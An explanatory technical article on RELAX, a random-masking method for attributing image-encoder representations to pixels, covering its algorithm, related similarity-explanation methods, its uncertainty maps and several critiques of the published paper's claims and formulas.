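# RELAX: Explaining Learned Image Representations by Masking

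## What it means to explain a representation

RELAX (Representation Learning Explainability) is a method for finding which parts of an image determine its representation, the list of numbers a neural network turns it into. It hides random parts of the image a few thousand times and measures how much the numbers change each time. It doesn't need labels or a classifier. The first version, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues' *RELAX* (2021), went online on 19 December 2021. It had six authors, with Kristoffer Wickstrøm first and Robert Jenssen last, all from the physics and technology department of UiT The Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø. Ahcène Boubekki had joined as a seventh author by the February 2022 revision, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the finished paper, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues' *RELAX* (2023), in March 2023.

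### Encoders, representations and importance maps

An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an image to a fixed-length vector called the image's representation. A good encoder gives similar vectors to images with similar content, so a program can search, group or classify images by comparing a few hundred or a few thousand numbers instead of pixels.

One way to get an encoder is to train a classifier on labelled photographs and remove its last layer. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because it derives the training task from the images themselves. SimCLR, a widely used self-supervised framework, trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to copies of different photographs. SwAV groups the vectors around a set of learned "prototypes" and trains the encoder so that the vector of one altered copy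 can be used to predict which prototypes another copy of the same photograph belongs to. Wickstrøm and colleagues ran most of their experiments on encoders trained with these two methods and on one trained with labels. All three were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design, trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

An importance map gives every pixel a score for how much it matters to some output. People usually view it as a heat map over the picture, with red for high scores and blue for low.

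### The trouble with a vector

Most methods for making such maps were developed for classifiers. A classifier outputs one score per class. The user picks a class, say "dog", and asks which pixels raised its score. Gradient methods calculate how much the dog score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Both start from a single number whose meaning the user knows.

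*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the point with an idealised predictor for prostate cancer that has two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and the risk without. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either output, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. The components of an encoder's representation have no such labels, so a user would have little reason to ask which pixels drive component 731, for example.

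*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) measured how much each component of a representation contributes to the similarity between two images. It used 1,000 pairs of images from the same class and a face-recognition network that produces 512 numbers per image (a ResNet-50 produces 2,048). The top ten components together accounted for less than 30% of the similarity, so an explanation of such a representation has to cover more or less the whole vector rather than a few components.

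The simplest way to do that is to compute a gradient map for every component and take the average. Wickstrøm and colleagues use this as their baseline:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f(X)_d$$

Here *X* is the image, *f* the encoder, *D* the number of components, and ∇*f*(*X*)<sub>*d*</sub> the map of how strongly component *d* responds to a small change in each pixel. The authors expected this sort of averaging to produce noise. In an appendix, they argue that many components carry no relevant information about the input, yet each still adds its map to the average.

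The baseline has a second weakness. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, the baseline explains only one number, the mean of all the entries in the vector, and that mean has no obvious use. Changes in different components can also cancel. If brightening a pixel raises one component by 3 and lowers another by 3, the baseline gives the pixel a score of zero even though the vector has changed substantially.

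The paper's evidence of noise is two photographs. In one, of a dog, the gradient map and the RELAX map both fall on the dog, but the gradient map is far more scattered. In the other, which has two objects, the gradient map highlights the gap between them. The authors chose both photographs, and averaging may not be the only cause of the noise. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) points out that gradients in deep networks become larger, more erratic and less informative with every added layer, which would also degrade a gradient map of a single class score.

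The choice of baseline affects every comparison with RELAX. The 2021 version compared RELAX with only this one baseline, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conceded there that the shortage of baselines weakened their evaluation. The published paper adds four more (Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM), but builds them all on the same equal-weight average. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead weight each component by its own value, so inactive components contribute nothing.

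### Why the authors wanted such a map

Researchers usually grade an encoder by training a simple classifier on its vectors and reporting the accuracy. The paper's main argument is that two encoders can get the same accuracy while relying on different things in the picture. Its example is a photograph with one bird in the foreground and a less conspicuous one behind it. On the RELAX maps, all three encoders depend on the front bird. The label-trained encoder and SwAV also put weight on the second bird, but SimCLR puts very little there. If the maps are right, this is a fair illustration of a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

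Wickstrøm and colleagues' next reason is clustering. A common way to sort unlabelled images is to run k-means on their representations, assigning each image to the nearest of *k* cluster centres. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues) had introduced a method for investigating which features characterise a cluster's members in June 2019, although Wickstrøm and colleagues say that none existed. It shows that a k-means model is equivalent to a small neural network. When the clustering runs on an encoder's output, the equivalent network is the encoder plus two extra layers, and an LRP-type procedure can then carry the cluster score back to the pixels. This arguably answers the clustering question more directly than RELAX does, since a RELAX map concerns one image's vector and makes no reference to any cluster centre.

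The last reason is medical. The paper cites a 2019 survey by Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which clinicians said they would need both explanations and an indication of uncertainty to trust a model. RELAX therefore produces a second map, which shows the uncertainty of the first.

### From colonoscopies to representations

The group had worked on uncertainty before RELAX. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) trained networks to outline polyps, growths that can turn into colon cancer, in 912 colonoscopy images from 36 patients. They argued that most physicians would be reluctant to make a diagnosis from a single outline without knowing how uncertain the prediction was or what it was based on, so they provided both. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo Dropout, which repeats the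 prediction with random units in the network switched off, and calculated a standard deviation for every pixel from ten repeats. A separate gradient map showed which pixels had influenced the outline.

In one test image, one network mistook a ridge of the colon wall for a polyp. The uncertainty map showed high uncertainty along that ridge, and the gradient map showed that the network was responding to the ridge's edges. A doctor who saw both maps would have had reason to doubt that the polyp was real.

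The 2018 study estimated the uncertainty of the prediction. The group later estimated the uncertainty of the explanation instead, first with Dropout (2020) and then with ensembles of several networks (2021). Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *REPEAT*, their successor to RELAX, that neither method carries over easily to a finished encoder. The Dropout method only works if the encoder contains Dropout, and an ensemble is little help to someone who wants to understand one particular encoder. RELAX estimates uncertainty from its random masks, which can be used with any encoder.

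Funding came largely from Visual Intelligence, a research centre that Jenssen directs. UiT's staff page *Robert Jenssen* describes it as a Centre for Research-based Innovation with eight years of funding from the Research Council of Norway and a consortium of private and public partners. The published paper acknowledges the same grant, along with a UiT initiative on data-driven health technology. Work on medical uses continued in 2022, when the centre hosted a talk in Oslo by Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, *Explaining representations for medical image retrieval*.

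The authors have said little in public about trustworthy AI outside their papers. In the abstract of a University of Copenhagen talk, *XAI for representation learning*, Jenssen observes that explainability research largely looks for the input features behind supervised class predictions. The plainest statement about trust is in an appendix to the 2021 version, where Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that undue trust in a model because of its explanation "might lead to erroneous or unfair decisions", and that users with little expertise might misread the maps. They therefore recommend attaching uncertainty to explanations. This is reasonable, though the 2021 version has no experiment with users to support it.

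### Was RELAX the first?

The abstract of both versions calls RELAX "the first approach for attribution-based explanations of representations", where "attribution-based" means that every input feature gets an importance score. Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, because by December 2021 several groups had published methods that explain why an encoder gives two images similar vectors. The related-work section of the RELAX paper mentions none of them.

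Stylianou and colleagues had a method for explaining the similarity between two image representations in January 2019. In many networks, the representation is the average of smaller vectors, one for each position on a coarse grid over the image. The cosine similarity of two representations, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore exactly a sum of terms, one per grid position, and these terms form a heat map without the need for masks or gradients.

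BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues published in March 2020, deals with vector outputs by running LRP separately for every component of both images' vectors. According to the RELAX appendix, this is likely to be noisy. For each component, BiLRP multiplies the map from one image by the map from the other instead of averaging the results, then adds up the products to get a score for every pair of pixels. In a common type of network with no bias terms, these scores sum exactly to the similarity. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that the method has since spread to text encoders.

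Two methods from 2019 come closer still, because they use masks. Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019), in *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, wanted to show users of an image search engine why a result had matched their query. They slid a small blank square across the retrieved image, encoded each altered copy, and measured the distance between its vector and the query's. If *D* is the original distance and *D′* the distance with the square in place, the hidden region scores max(*D′* − *D*, 0), and a pixel's importance is the average score of all the squares that covered it. They ran this on ResNet-50 features and called it "label-free".

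If the search returns the query image itself, *D* is zero and *D′* is the distance between the image's representation and that of its masked copy. RELAX makes the same comparison, but with random masks instead of sliding squares and a different measure of distance. Running Dong and colleagues' software on an image already in the database would therefore have given a rough version of RELAX two years before RELAX appeared. In March 2021, also before RELAX, *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* extended the idea to masking both images at once.

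The work closest to RELAX is probably *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019), which adapted four existing methods for explaining classifiers to similarity scores. These included RISE, the 2018 random-mask method on which RELAX also builds, and LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model to a network's outputs. The RELAX appendix gives LIME as an example of a method with no obvious adaptation to representations, because it needs predictions and labels, but Plummer and colleagues had fitted its stand-in model to similarity scores instead.

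All of these methods explain a comparison between two images, so their results depend on both. Plummer and colleagues stress that replacing one image of the pair can change which features stand out in the other. RELAX compares an image only with masked copies of itself, so its map describes that image alone. This difference matters to someone who wants to know what an encoder has picked up from a single photograph, even if the step from the earlier methods is short. Crabbé and van der Schaar similarly credit the LRP-based work with scoring features without labels, but describe it as restricted to particular settings such as clustering and similarity. Their own general method appeared in March 2022, three months after RELAX.

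The introduction to the 2021 version presented RELAX as "a new framework" and claimed priority only for its uncertainty estimates, which none of the similarity methods above provides. By 2023 the same passage called RELAX "the first framework for explaining representations" and treated uncertainty as an additional feature. The earlier, narrower claim was more accurate. *REPEAT*, a later paper by Wickstrøm and colleagues, lists a 2021 method from single-cell genomics among those that explain representations, but still omits the work on image similarity.

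## How RELAX finds the pixels that matter

RELAX takes most of its procedure from RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method for explaining classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplied a photograph by thousands of random masks, ran the classifier on every masked copy and recorded the score for the class of interest. A pixel's importance is the average score over the copies in which that pixel stays visible:

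$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

Here *I* is the image, *M* a random mask, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, λ the pixel, and *f* the classifier's score for the class. The method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. In one example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a picture of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

RELAX replaces the class score with the similarity between the masked copy's vector and the original image's vector.

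### The algorithm

1. Encode the image *X* to get its representation *h*.
2. Draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, giving each cell a one with probability 0.5.
3. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256×256 pixels, so that each cell spans about 32×32, and crop a 224×224 mask from it at a random position.
4. Multiply the image by the mask and encode the result to get a second vector, *h̄*.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity *s*(*h*, *h̄*).
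6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new masks, 3,000 times in all, and average the similarities for each pixel, weighting each one by the mask's value at that pixel.

In symbols, the importance of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is:

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[s(h, \bar{h})\, M_{ij}\right]$$

RELAX makes its masks the same way as RISE. A 7×7 grid allows 2<sup>49</sup> possible masks, while switching each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image on or off independently would allow 2<sup>50,176</sup>. Petsiuk and colleagues also feared that changing scattered single pixels would shift a network's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Enlarging the grid smoothly avoids sharp edges, which a network can mistake for an object. They mention that a classifier may take an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. The random crop shifts the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so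 the final map is finer than the grid.

The procedure is slow because each map takes 3,001 runs of the encoder. *Finding NEM-U* proposes a faster alternative, a network that produces an occlusion-style map in parallel with the representation.

The formula above leaves out a step that Wickstrøm and colleagues include in Algorithm 1, the version they used for all their experiments. There they also divide by the sum of the masks:

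$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

With an unlimited number of masks, dividing by the sum of each pixel's mask values would only double every score, because the average mask value is 0.5 everywhere. With 3,000 masks, it also removes some noise. If the similarity were 0.6 whatever the mask hid, the correct map would be flat, and Algorithm 1 would produce a flat map. Without the division, pixels that happened to stay visible slightly more often would get higher scores, typically by a percent or two. RISE has the same problem because it divides by the expected mask value rather than the actual sum.

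This may be partly why Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, had trouble with RISE's weighted sum. They wanted to explain the distance between two items in a representation space, but the distances for different masks typically differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights barely distinguished one mask from another. Instead, they ranked the masks by distance, kept a fixed percentage from the top, the bottom or both, and added those up without weights.

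### A four-cell example

For example, an image might have four cells, one containing an object and three containing background. Each cell stays visible with probability 0.5. The similarity is 1 if the object is visible and 0.2 if it isn't, regardless of which background cells are visible.

Every mask that keeps the object gives a similarity of 1, so the object's normalised importance is 1.0. Half the masks that keep a given background cell also keep the object, and the other half give a similarity of 0.2, so the cell's normalised importance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without the division by the mask sum, the object's importance would be 0.5 and the cell's would be 0.3.

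The background gets 0.6 even though it has no effect on the representation, because every pixel without influence gets the average similarity over all masks. You can therefore interpret a score of 0.6 only by comparing it with the other scores in the same map. Comparing maps from different images or encoders is risky for the same reason. If the similarity fell only to 0.98 when the object disappeared, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.99, but a heat map that stretches its colours from the lowest score to the highest would look the same.

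*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input, and labels RISE's way of summarising the results "mean when included". A simpler way is to hide one cell at a time and record how far the similarity falls. In the example, this gives the object 0.8 and the background 0, which is easier to read.

However, hiding one cell at a time fails when an image contains the same information twice. Suppose two of the four cells contain similar birds, and the similarity stays at 1 as long as either bird is visible. Hiding one bird changes nothing, so both birds score 0. Random masks sometimes hide both birds, so RELAX gives each bird 1.0 and each background cell 0.8. Both birds still score higher than the background, although the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2.

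### Cosine or Euclidean distance

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it has no settings to tune, which is convenient when there are no labels to tune them on. Many self-supervised frameworks, including SimCLR, also use it in training. The paper also cites earlier arguments that the direction of a network's vectors carries most of the meaning, and their length much less.

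The RELAX paper tested its use of the cosine on 100 images by replacing it with the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. One measure was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object that people have marked. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the label-trained encoder scored 85.0% with the cosine and 31.7% with the Euclidean distance. SimCLR fell from 88.7% to 34.7%, and SwAV from 87.0% to 34.0%. The paper concluded that a vector's direction matters more than its length.

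The gap is suspiciously large. Unlike a similarity, a distance is zero for identical vectors and grows as they move apart, so putting a raw distance into the RELAX formula inverts the map. In the four-cell example, if the distance were 0 with the object visible and 0.8 without it, the object would score 0 and the background 0.4. Wickstrøm and colleagues don't mention whether they reversed the distance's sign.

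The numbers are consistent with an inverted map. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a sign-reversed distance would rank the masks exactly as the cosine does. Any difference has to come from the vectors' lengths, and it would be surprising if length alone caused a drop of more than 50 percentage points. RELAX also reports the share of top-scoring pixels that lie on marked objects. With the label-trained encoder on VOC, the Euclidean maps scored 34.5%, while the worst gradient baseline in the main experiments scored 51.9% on a larger sample. This doesn't prove that the sign was wrong, but the test is weak evidence about direction and length until someone confirms the sign and repeats it.

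### Zeros, noise and blocks

RELAX hides pixels by setting them to zero. The encoders receive images with the average ImageNet colour subtracted, so zero corresponds to a brownish grey rather than black. Photographs with large grey patches are unlike the training data, so a fall in similarity might partly reflect the patches themselves rather than the content they hide.

To check this, Wickstrøm and colleagues filled the masked areas with random noise instead of zeros, matching the noise to the mean and spread of the data at each pixel. The results hardly changed, with a largest difference of three percentage points on any localisation measure. On the VOC pointing game, the label-trained encoder scored 86.6% with zeros and 86.0% with noise, while SwAV did slightly better with noise.

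This is reassuring about the choice between zeros and noise, but neither grey nor noise looks like a photograph. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove features consistently with the rules of probability is to average over what could plausibly fill the gap, given everything still visible. For an image, that would mean filling the gap with realistic content, which the RELAX experiments didn't include.

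The shape of the masks matters more. Switching off single pixels at random failed on the paper's example image, probably because an object stays recognisable with half its pixels missing if the gaps are small and scattered. Masks that remove square blocks did much better. The table gives pointing-game scores in per cent for the default masks and three block sizes, on VOC and COCO, another dataset with marked objects.

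| Masks | Label-trained, COCO | Label-trained, VOC | SimCLR, COCO | SimCLR, VOC | SwAV, COCO | SwAV, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 67.8 | 84.7 |
| Blocks, size 16 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 77.3 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Blocks, size 20 | 79.1 | 87.7 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 70.7 | 84.6 |
| Blocks, size 50 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 67.0 | 85.3 |

At least one block size beats the default in five of the six columns, though for SwAV on VOC the margin is within the variation between runs. The authors rejected blocks because the best size depends on the objects in the picture, and tuning it for every image would be impractical. This isn't entirely convincing, since a fixed size of 20 beat the default in four columns without per-image tuning. The default compares better on the share of top-scoring pixels that lie on objects, where size 20 wins only one column.

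The grid size is also fixed at 7×7. RELAX takes this grid from RISE, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE sometimes gave noisy maps, especially for objects of varying sizes.

### RISE with a different score

Wickstrøm and colleagues also interpret importance geometrically. Up to scaling, a pixel's importance is the inner product between the image's vector and a weighted average of the vectors of its masked copies, where each copy's weight is proportional to how visible the pixel is in that copy. This holds for cosine similarity and for any other similarity that is an inner product in some space (a kernel).

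There is a simpler way to describe the method. For any image *x̃*, define a score that measures its similarity to the image under study:

$$g(\tilde{x}) = s\big(f(X), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

This is a single number, so RISE can explain it as it would a class score. The result is the RELAX importance map, except for the division by the actual mask sum. Wrapping the encoder in this one function is therefore enough to make RISE work for representations, although Wickstrøm and colleagues write that RISE "is not transferable for explaining representations".

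Covert and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that removing features can explain virtually any function, including a hidden layer of a network. Petsiuk (2021), in *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, weighted RISE masks by the similarity between vectors that describe detected objects. Plummer and colleagues had already adapted RISE to pairs of images, so RELAX's own addition to the importance map is to compare an image's representation with those of its masked copies.

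### Importance relative to what?

Label-Free Feature Importance, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, also compares an image with itself, but it works with many existing explanation methods. It turns the encoder's output into a single number with a dot product:

$$g_X(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(X), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(X)\, f_d(\tilde{x})$$

The user then applies any linear importance method to this function. In a linear method, the map for a sum of functions is the sum of their maps, so a single map of *g* equals the weighted sum of the maps for all the components, and the user doesn't have to compute each of those maps separately.

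Unlike the cosine, the dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors. Suppose the full image has the vector (3, 4) and a masked copy has (1.5, 2). The cosine is still 1, so RELAX measures no change, but the dot product has fallen from 25 to 12.5. The better choice depends on the use. A change of length doesn't affect an image search that ranks results by cosine similarity, so the map for that use should leave it out.

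Label-Free Feature Importance can also give scores with a meaningful total. Some importance methods satisfy completeness, which means that their scores add up to the output minus a fixed baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their extension preserves completeness, so the scores add up to the squared length of the representation minus a baseline. RELAX does not have this property. In the four-cell example, its normalised scores add up to 2.8, which has no meaning as a total. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, would give the object 0.8 and the background 0, which add up to the difference between the fully visible image and a fully hidden one.

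A plain gradient doesn't work with RELAX's cosine score, because an image's similarity to itself is already at its maximum, where the gradient is zero. With the dot product, the gradient is half the gradient of the representation vector's squared length, so the map shows only which pixels make the vector longer or shorter. Masking avoids both problems because it makes large changes to the image.

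Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object to the self-comparison itself. A user may want to know why an image resembles pictures of dogs, for example, and its similarity to itself can't answer that. They also point out that a masked copy can drift away from the original in any direction, including towards vectors that correspond to no meaningful picture. Their method, COCOA, asks the user for a set of images to compare with (the corpus, *C*) and a contrasting set (the foil, *F*):

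$$g(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(v)\big)$$

When the corpus is abnormal X-rays and the foil is normal ones, the map shows which pixels make the encoder represent a given X-ray as abnormal. If the corpus contains only the image itself and there is no foil, the formula reduces to RELAX's score.

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using corpora of 100 images from one class and foils of 1,500 random training images. They started from a blurred copy of an image, restored its pixels in order of importance, and measured how quickly a classifier recognised the corpus's class. Higher scores are better. On bone X-rays, COCOA scored 0.807 and cosine self-similarity scored 0.631, both computed with integrated gradients rather than masks. For SimCLR on ImageNet, COCOA scored 0.422 against 0.362.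 It did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at 0.386 against 0.403. The test measures evidence of one particular class, which COCOA is designed to find and RELAX isn't, so the results are better evidence that comparing an image with a corpus and foils changes the map than that RELAX's maps are poor.

Meijer and Bos let the user compare an image with any single item. With CLIP, which encodes images and text into the same space, that item can be a caption. A photograph of a dog and a car can then have separate maps for "a dog" and "a car", whereas RELAX produces one map for the whole vector.

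### Where, but not what

All these maps show which regions affect a score, but not what information the vector contains about those regions. If a RELAX map is red on a bird, the encoder might be responding to its species, its colour or only its outline. Hiding the head and hiding the tail could both lower the similarity to 0.7 while moving the vector in unrelated directions. Rotating the entire representation space would change the components of every vector but leave every RELAX map unchanged.

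Wickstrøm and colleagues applied RELAX to histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method from 2005 that describes an image by the directions of its edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the SimCLR and SwAV maps concentrated on the cat, while the HOG map was more spread out and put much of its weight on a cord running along the stairs. The researchers convincingly attribute this to HOG's response to sharp lines, but they know about that response from HOG's design, not from the map. If a neural encoder had produced the same map, they would have needed another test to find out whether the cord's edges, colour or texture had mattered.

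## What RELAX's uncertainty measures

Alongside the importance map, RELAX produces an uncertainty map with one value per pixel. Each value measures how much the similarity varies among the masks that keep that pixel visible. This variation can be large even when the importance score is exact, so the values are not error bars for how much the score would change in another run. Neither the variation among masks nor the change between runs indicates whether the pixel is important at all. In April 2025, Wickstrøm and colleagues published REPEAT to estimate that.

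### How many masks are enough

RELAX uses a finite number of random masks, so two runs on the same image give slightly different maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues derive a limit on this error. Each mask contributes a similarity between 0 and 1, multiplied by a mask value between 0 and 1 and divided by the number of masks, *N*. Replacing one mask can therefore shift a pixel's score by at most 1/*N*. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits the chance of an error of *t* or more:

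$$P(\text{error} \ge t) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for *N* gives the number of masks needed:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Both the 2021 and 2023 versions incorrectly state that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. With *t* = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 5.30/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks. With the same probability, 3,000 masks only guarantee an error below about 0.03.

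The guarantee also applies to each pixel separately, so at 99% confidence it could fail for about 500 of the 50,176 pixels. It doesn't cover the two transformer encoders in the paper's appendix, because the proof assumes that representations contain no negative numbers. That is true of a ResNet-50 but not of a typical transformer.

In practice, the error was far below the limit when the RELAX paper measured it over ten VOC images. The paper compared maps from increasing numbers of masks with a reference map, which used 10,000 masks and averaged ten runs. The authors attribute the gap to the proof's worst case, in which the similarity falls to 0. That hardly ever happens, because a mask never hides the whole image.

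Still, an error of 0.03 would be large for some maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues show a histogram of the RELAX scores for one VOC photograph, and all of them lie between about 0.79 and 0.81, so the error bound is larger than the difference between the most and least important pixels.

REPEAT has to run RELAX ten times, so Wickstrøm and colleagues looked for a way to use fewer masks. They measured similarities between 0.5 and 0.84 on 1,000 VOC images, using a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50. Their new formula multiplies the old one by the difference between those two values, 0.34. They report needing 1,258 masks for an error of 0.035 with a probability of 0.95, a much looser target than the error of 0.01 in the RELAX paper.

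The new formula gives 512 masks, which is too few. A pixel contributes 0 whenever the mask hides it, so the relevant range is 0 to 0.84, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives about 1,060 masks. The authors chose roughly 1,000 and accepted an error of 0.04, partly because they wanted the ten runs to differ from each other, and that choice still holds with the corrected number.

### The spread of the similarities

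The uncertainty that RELAX reports is a variance. Algorithm 1 effectively calculates it as follows, where *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the similarity for mask *n* and *R̄* the pixel's importance:

$$U_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n (s_n - \bar{R}_{ij})^2\, M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

In the four-cell example, every mask that keeps the object gives a similarity of 1, so the object's uncertainty is 0. The masks that keep a given background cell give a similarity of either 1 or 0.2. Both values differ by 0.4 from the cell's importance of 0.6, so its uncertainty is 0.4² = 0.16.

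Here the uncertainty map is just the importance map with high and low values swapped. The 0.16 measures how much the similarity still varies, with this cell visible, depending on whether the mask hides the object. It isn't doubt about the background's score, which is exactly 0.6, so using more masks wouldn't reduce it.

A user can turn this variance into an error bar by dividing it by the number of masks that kept the pixel and taking the square root. About 1,500 of the 3,000 masks keep the background cell, so its standard error is √(0.16/1500), or about 0.01. The error is probably smaller for photographs. Similarities that range from 0.5 to 0.84 can't have a standard deviation above 0.17, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.004.

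The masks used to calculate a pixel's uncertainty are mostly those that keep the pixel, so the variation in similarity comes from the other pixels. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead reason that hiding informative parts makes the similarity drop by varying amounts, so a big variation for a pixel means its explanation is uncertain. Their pictures often look like the four-cell example. In a COCO photograph of three elephants, the one in front has high importance and very low uncertainty for all three encoders, while a shaded elephant behind it has little importance and high uncertainty.

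The pattern can also reverse, so that the more important cells are the more uncertain ones. Suppose the similarity is 1 when two particular cells are both visible and 0.2 otherwise, perhaps because the encoder needs both halves of an object to recognise it. Those two cells each have an importance of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.16, while the two background cells each have an importance of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.12.

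The published formulas add some confusion. In 2021, Wickstrøm and colleagues defined uncertainty as the variance of the similarity multiplied by the mask value. The 2023 paper changed the definition to the average squared distance between the similarity and the importance score, weighted by the mask. It calls the corresponding calculation "two-pass", because it needs the finished importance map first. Taken literally, this formula uses the importance scores without the division by the mask sum, which are 0.5 for the object and 0.3 for the background. A visible object then appears to be 0.5 away from its own score even though its similarity never varies. For the original four-cell example, the formulas give:

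| Formula | Object | Background cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 definition | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Two-pass formula as printed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

Algorithm 1 needs only one pass because it updates both maps after every mask. RELAX compares it with the two-pass calculation on 50 VOC images and reports importance scores that differ by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the two-pass code had skipped the division, its scores would have been about half as large, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the code.

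### U-RELAX

U-RELAX uses the uncertainty map as a filter. It keeps a pixel's importance if the pixel's uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise sets the importance to zero. The threshold is the mean or median uncertainty of the image, multiplied by a factor γ. Wickstrøm and colleagues use the median and γ = 1, which zeroes the importance of about half the pixels in every image, regardless of how uncertain the map is overall. In their example, the filter removes the importance assigned to a bird in the background of a photograph. This improves the map only if the encoder doesn't use the bird.

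The 2021 version justified the filter by showing that it made maps less complex. It measured complexity as entropy, which is highest when all pixels have the same score. RELAX scored 1082.3 for all three encoders, and U-RELAX reduced this to 985.6 for the label-trained encoder, 993.9 for SimCLR and 999.1 for SwAV.

This is weak evidence. The highest possible entropy for a map of 50,176 pixels is ln(50,176) = 10.823, so the RELAX maps were at the maximum if the reported complexity scores are entropies multiplied by 100. The maps are nearly flat because every pixel has a similar, fairly high score. The entropy of a flat map depends only on how many pixels remain, and the complexity scores for U-RELAX are about what keeping 38%, 41% and 44% of the pixels would give. Deleting the same number of pixels at random would have reduced the complexity just as much.

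The 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that removing uncertain pixels makes explanations more faithful. Its faithfulness score is a correlation that uses a separate classifier to test whether the highlighted pixels matter, and higher is better. The main experiments used AlexNet as the classifier, and an appendix reports the same experiments with VGG13. Another appendix covers two transformer encoders: ViT, trained with labels, and MAE, trained without them.

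| Encoder | Classifier | RELAX | U-RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| SimCLR | AlexNet | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| SwAV | AlexNet | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Label-trained ResNet-50 | VGG13 | 24.0 | 29.3 |
| SimCLR | VGG13 | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| SwAV | VGG13 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| ViT | AlexNet | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| MAE | AlexNet | 15.4 | 23.7 |

The filter helps in five of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a large amount. It makes SwAV worse with both classifiers, and for SimCLR the result depends on the classifier. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest elsewhere that SwAV may rely on several regions at once because of its prototypes. If so, SwAV may resemble the example in which the encoder needs two cells together, and the filter would delete pixels that matter.

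The results also depend heavily on the threshold. With the median, lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduces the AlexNet score from 23.6 to 17.9 for the label-trained encoder, from 22.9 to 12.8 for SimCLR and from 18.3 to 13.5 for SwAV. All three lower scores are worse than plain RELAX's. This is presumably because the uncertainties in an image lie close together, so a slightly lower threshold deletes many more pixels. Using the mean instead of the median makes little difference at γ = 1. The authors tested no γ above 1, although the scores were still rising at that value, and they chose the setting using the same scores they report as the main result.

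The filter hardly changes how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on a marked object. On VOC, the label-trained encoder's pointing-game score goes from 86.6% to 86.4%. The share of top-scoring pixels that lie on marked objects falls further, from 70.2% to 64.7% for the label-trained encoder and from 69.1% to 59.5% for SwAV. The paper attributes this to the filter removing uncertain pixels near the edges of objects. Participants in a small user study also preferred the unfiltered version, giving RELAX 79 of 130 votes and U-RELAX 29.

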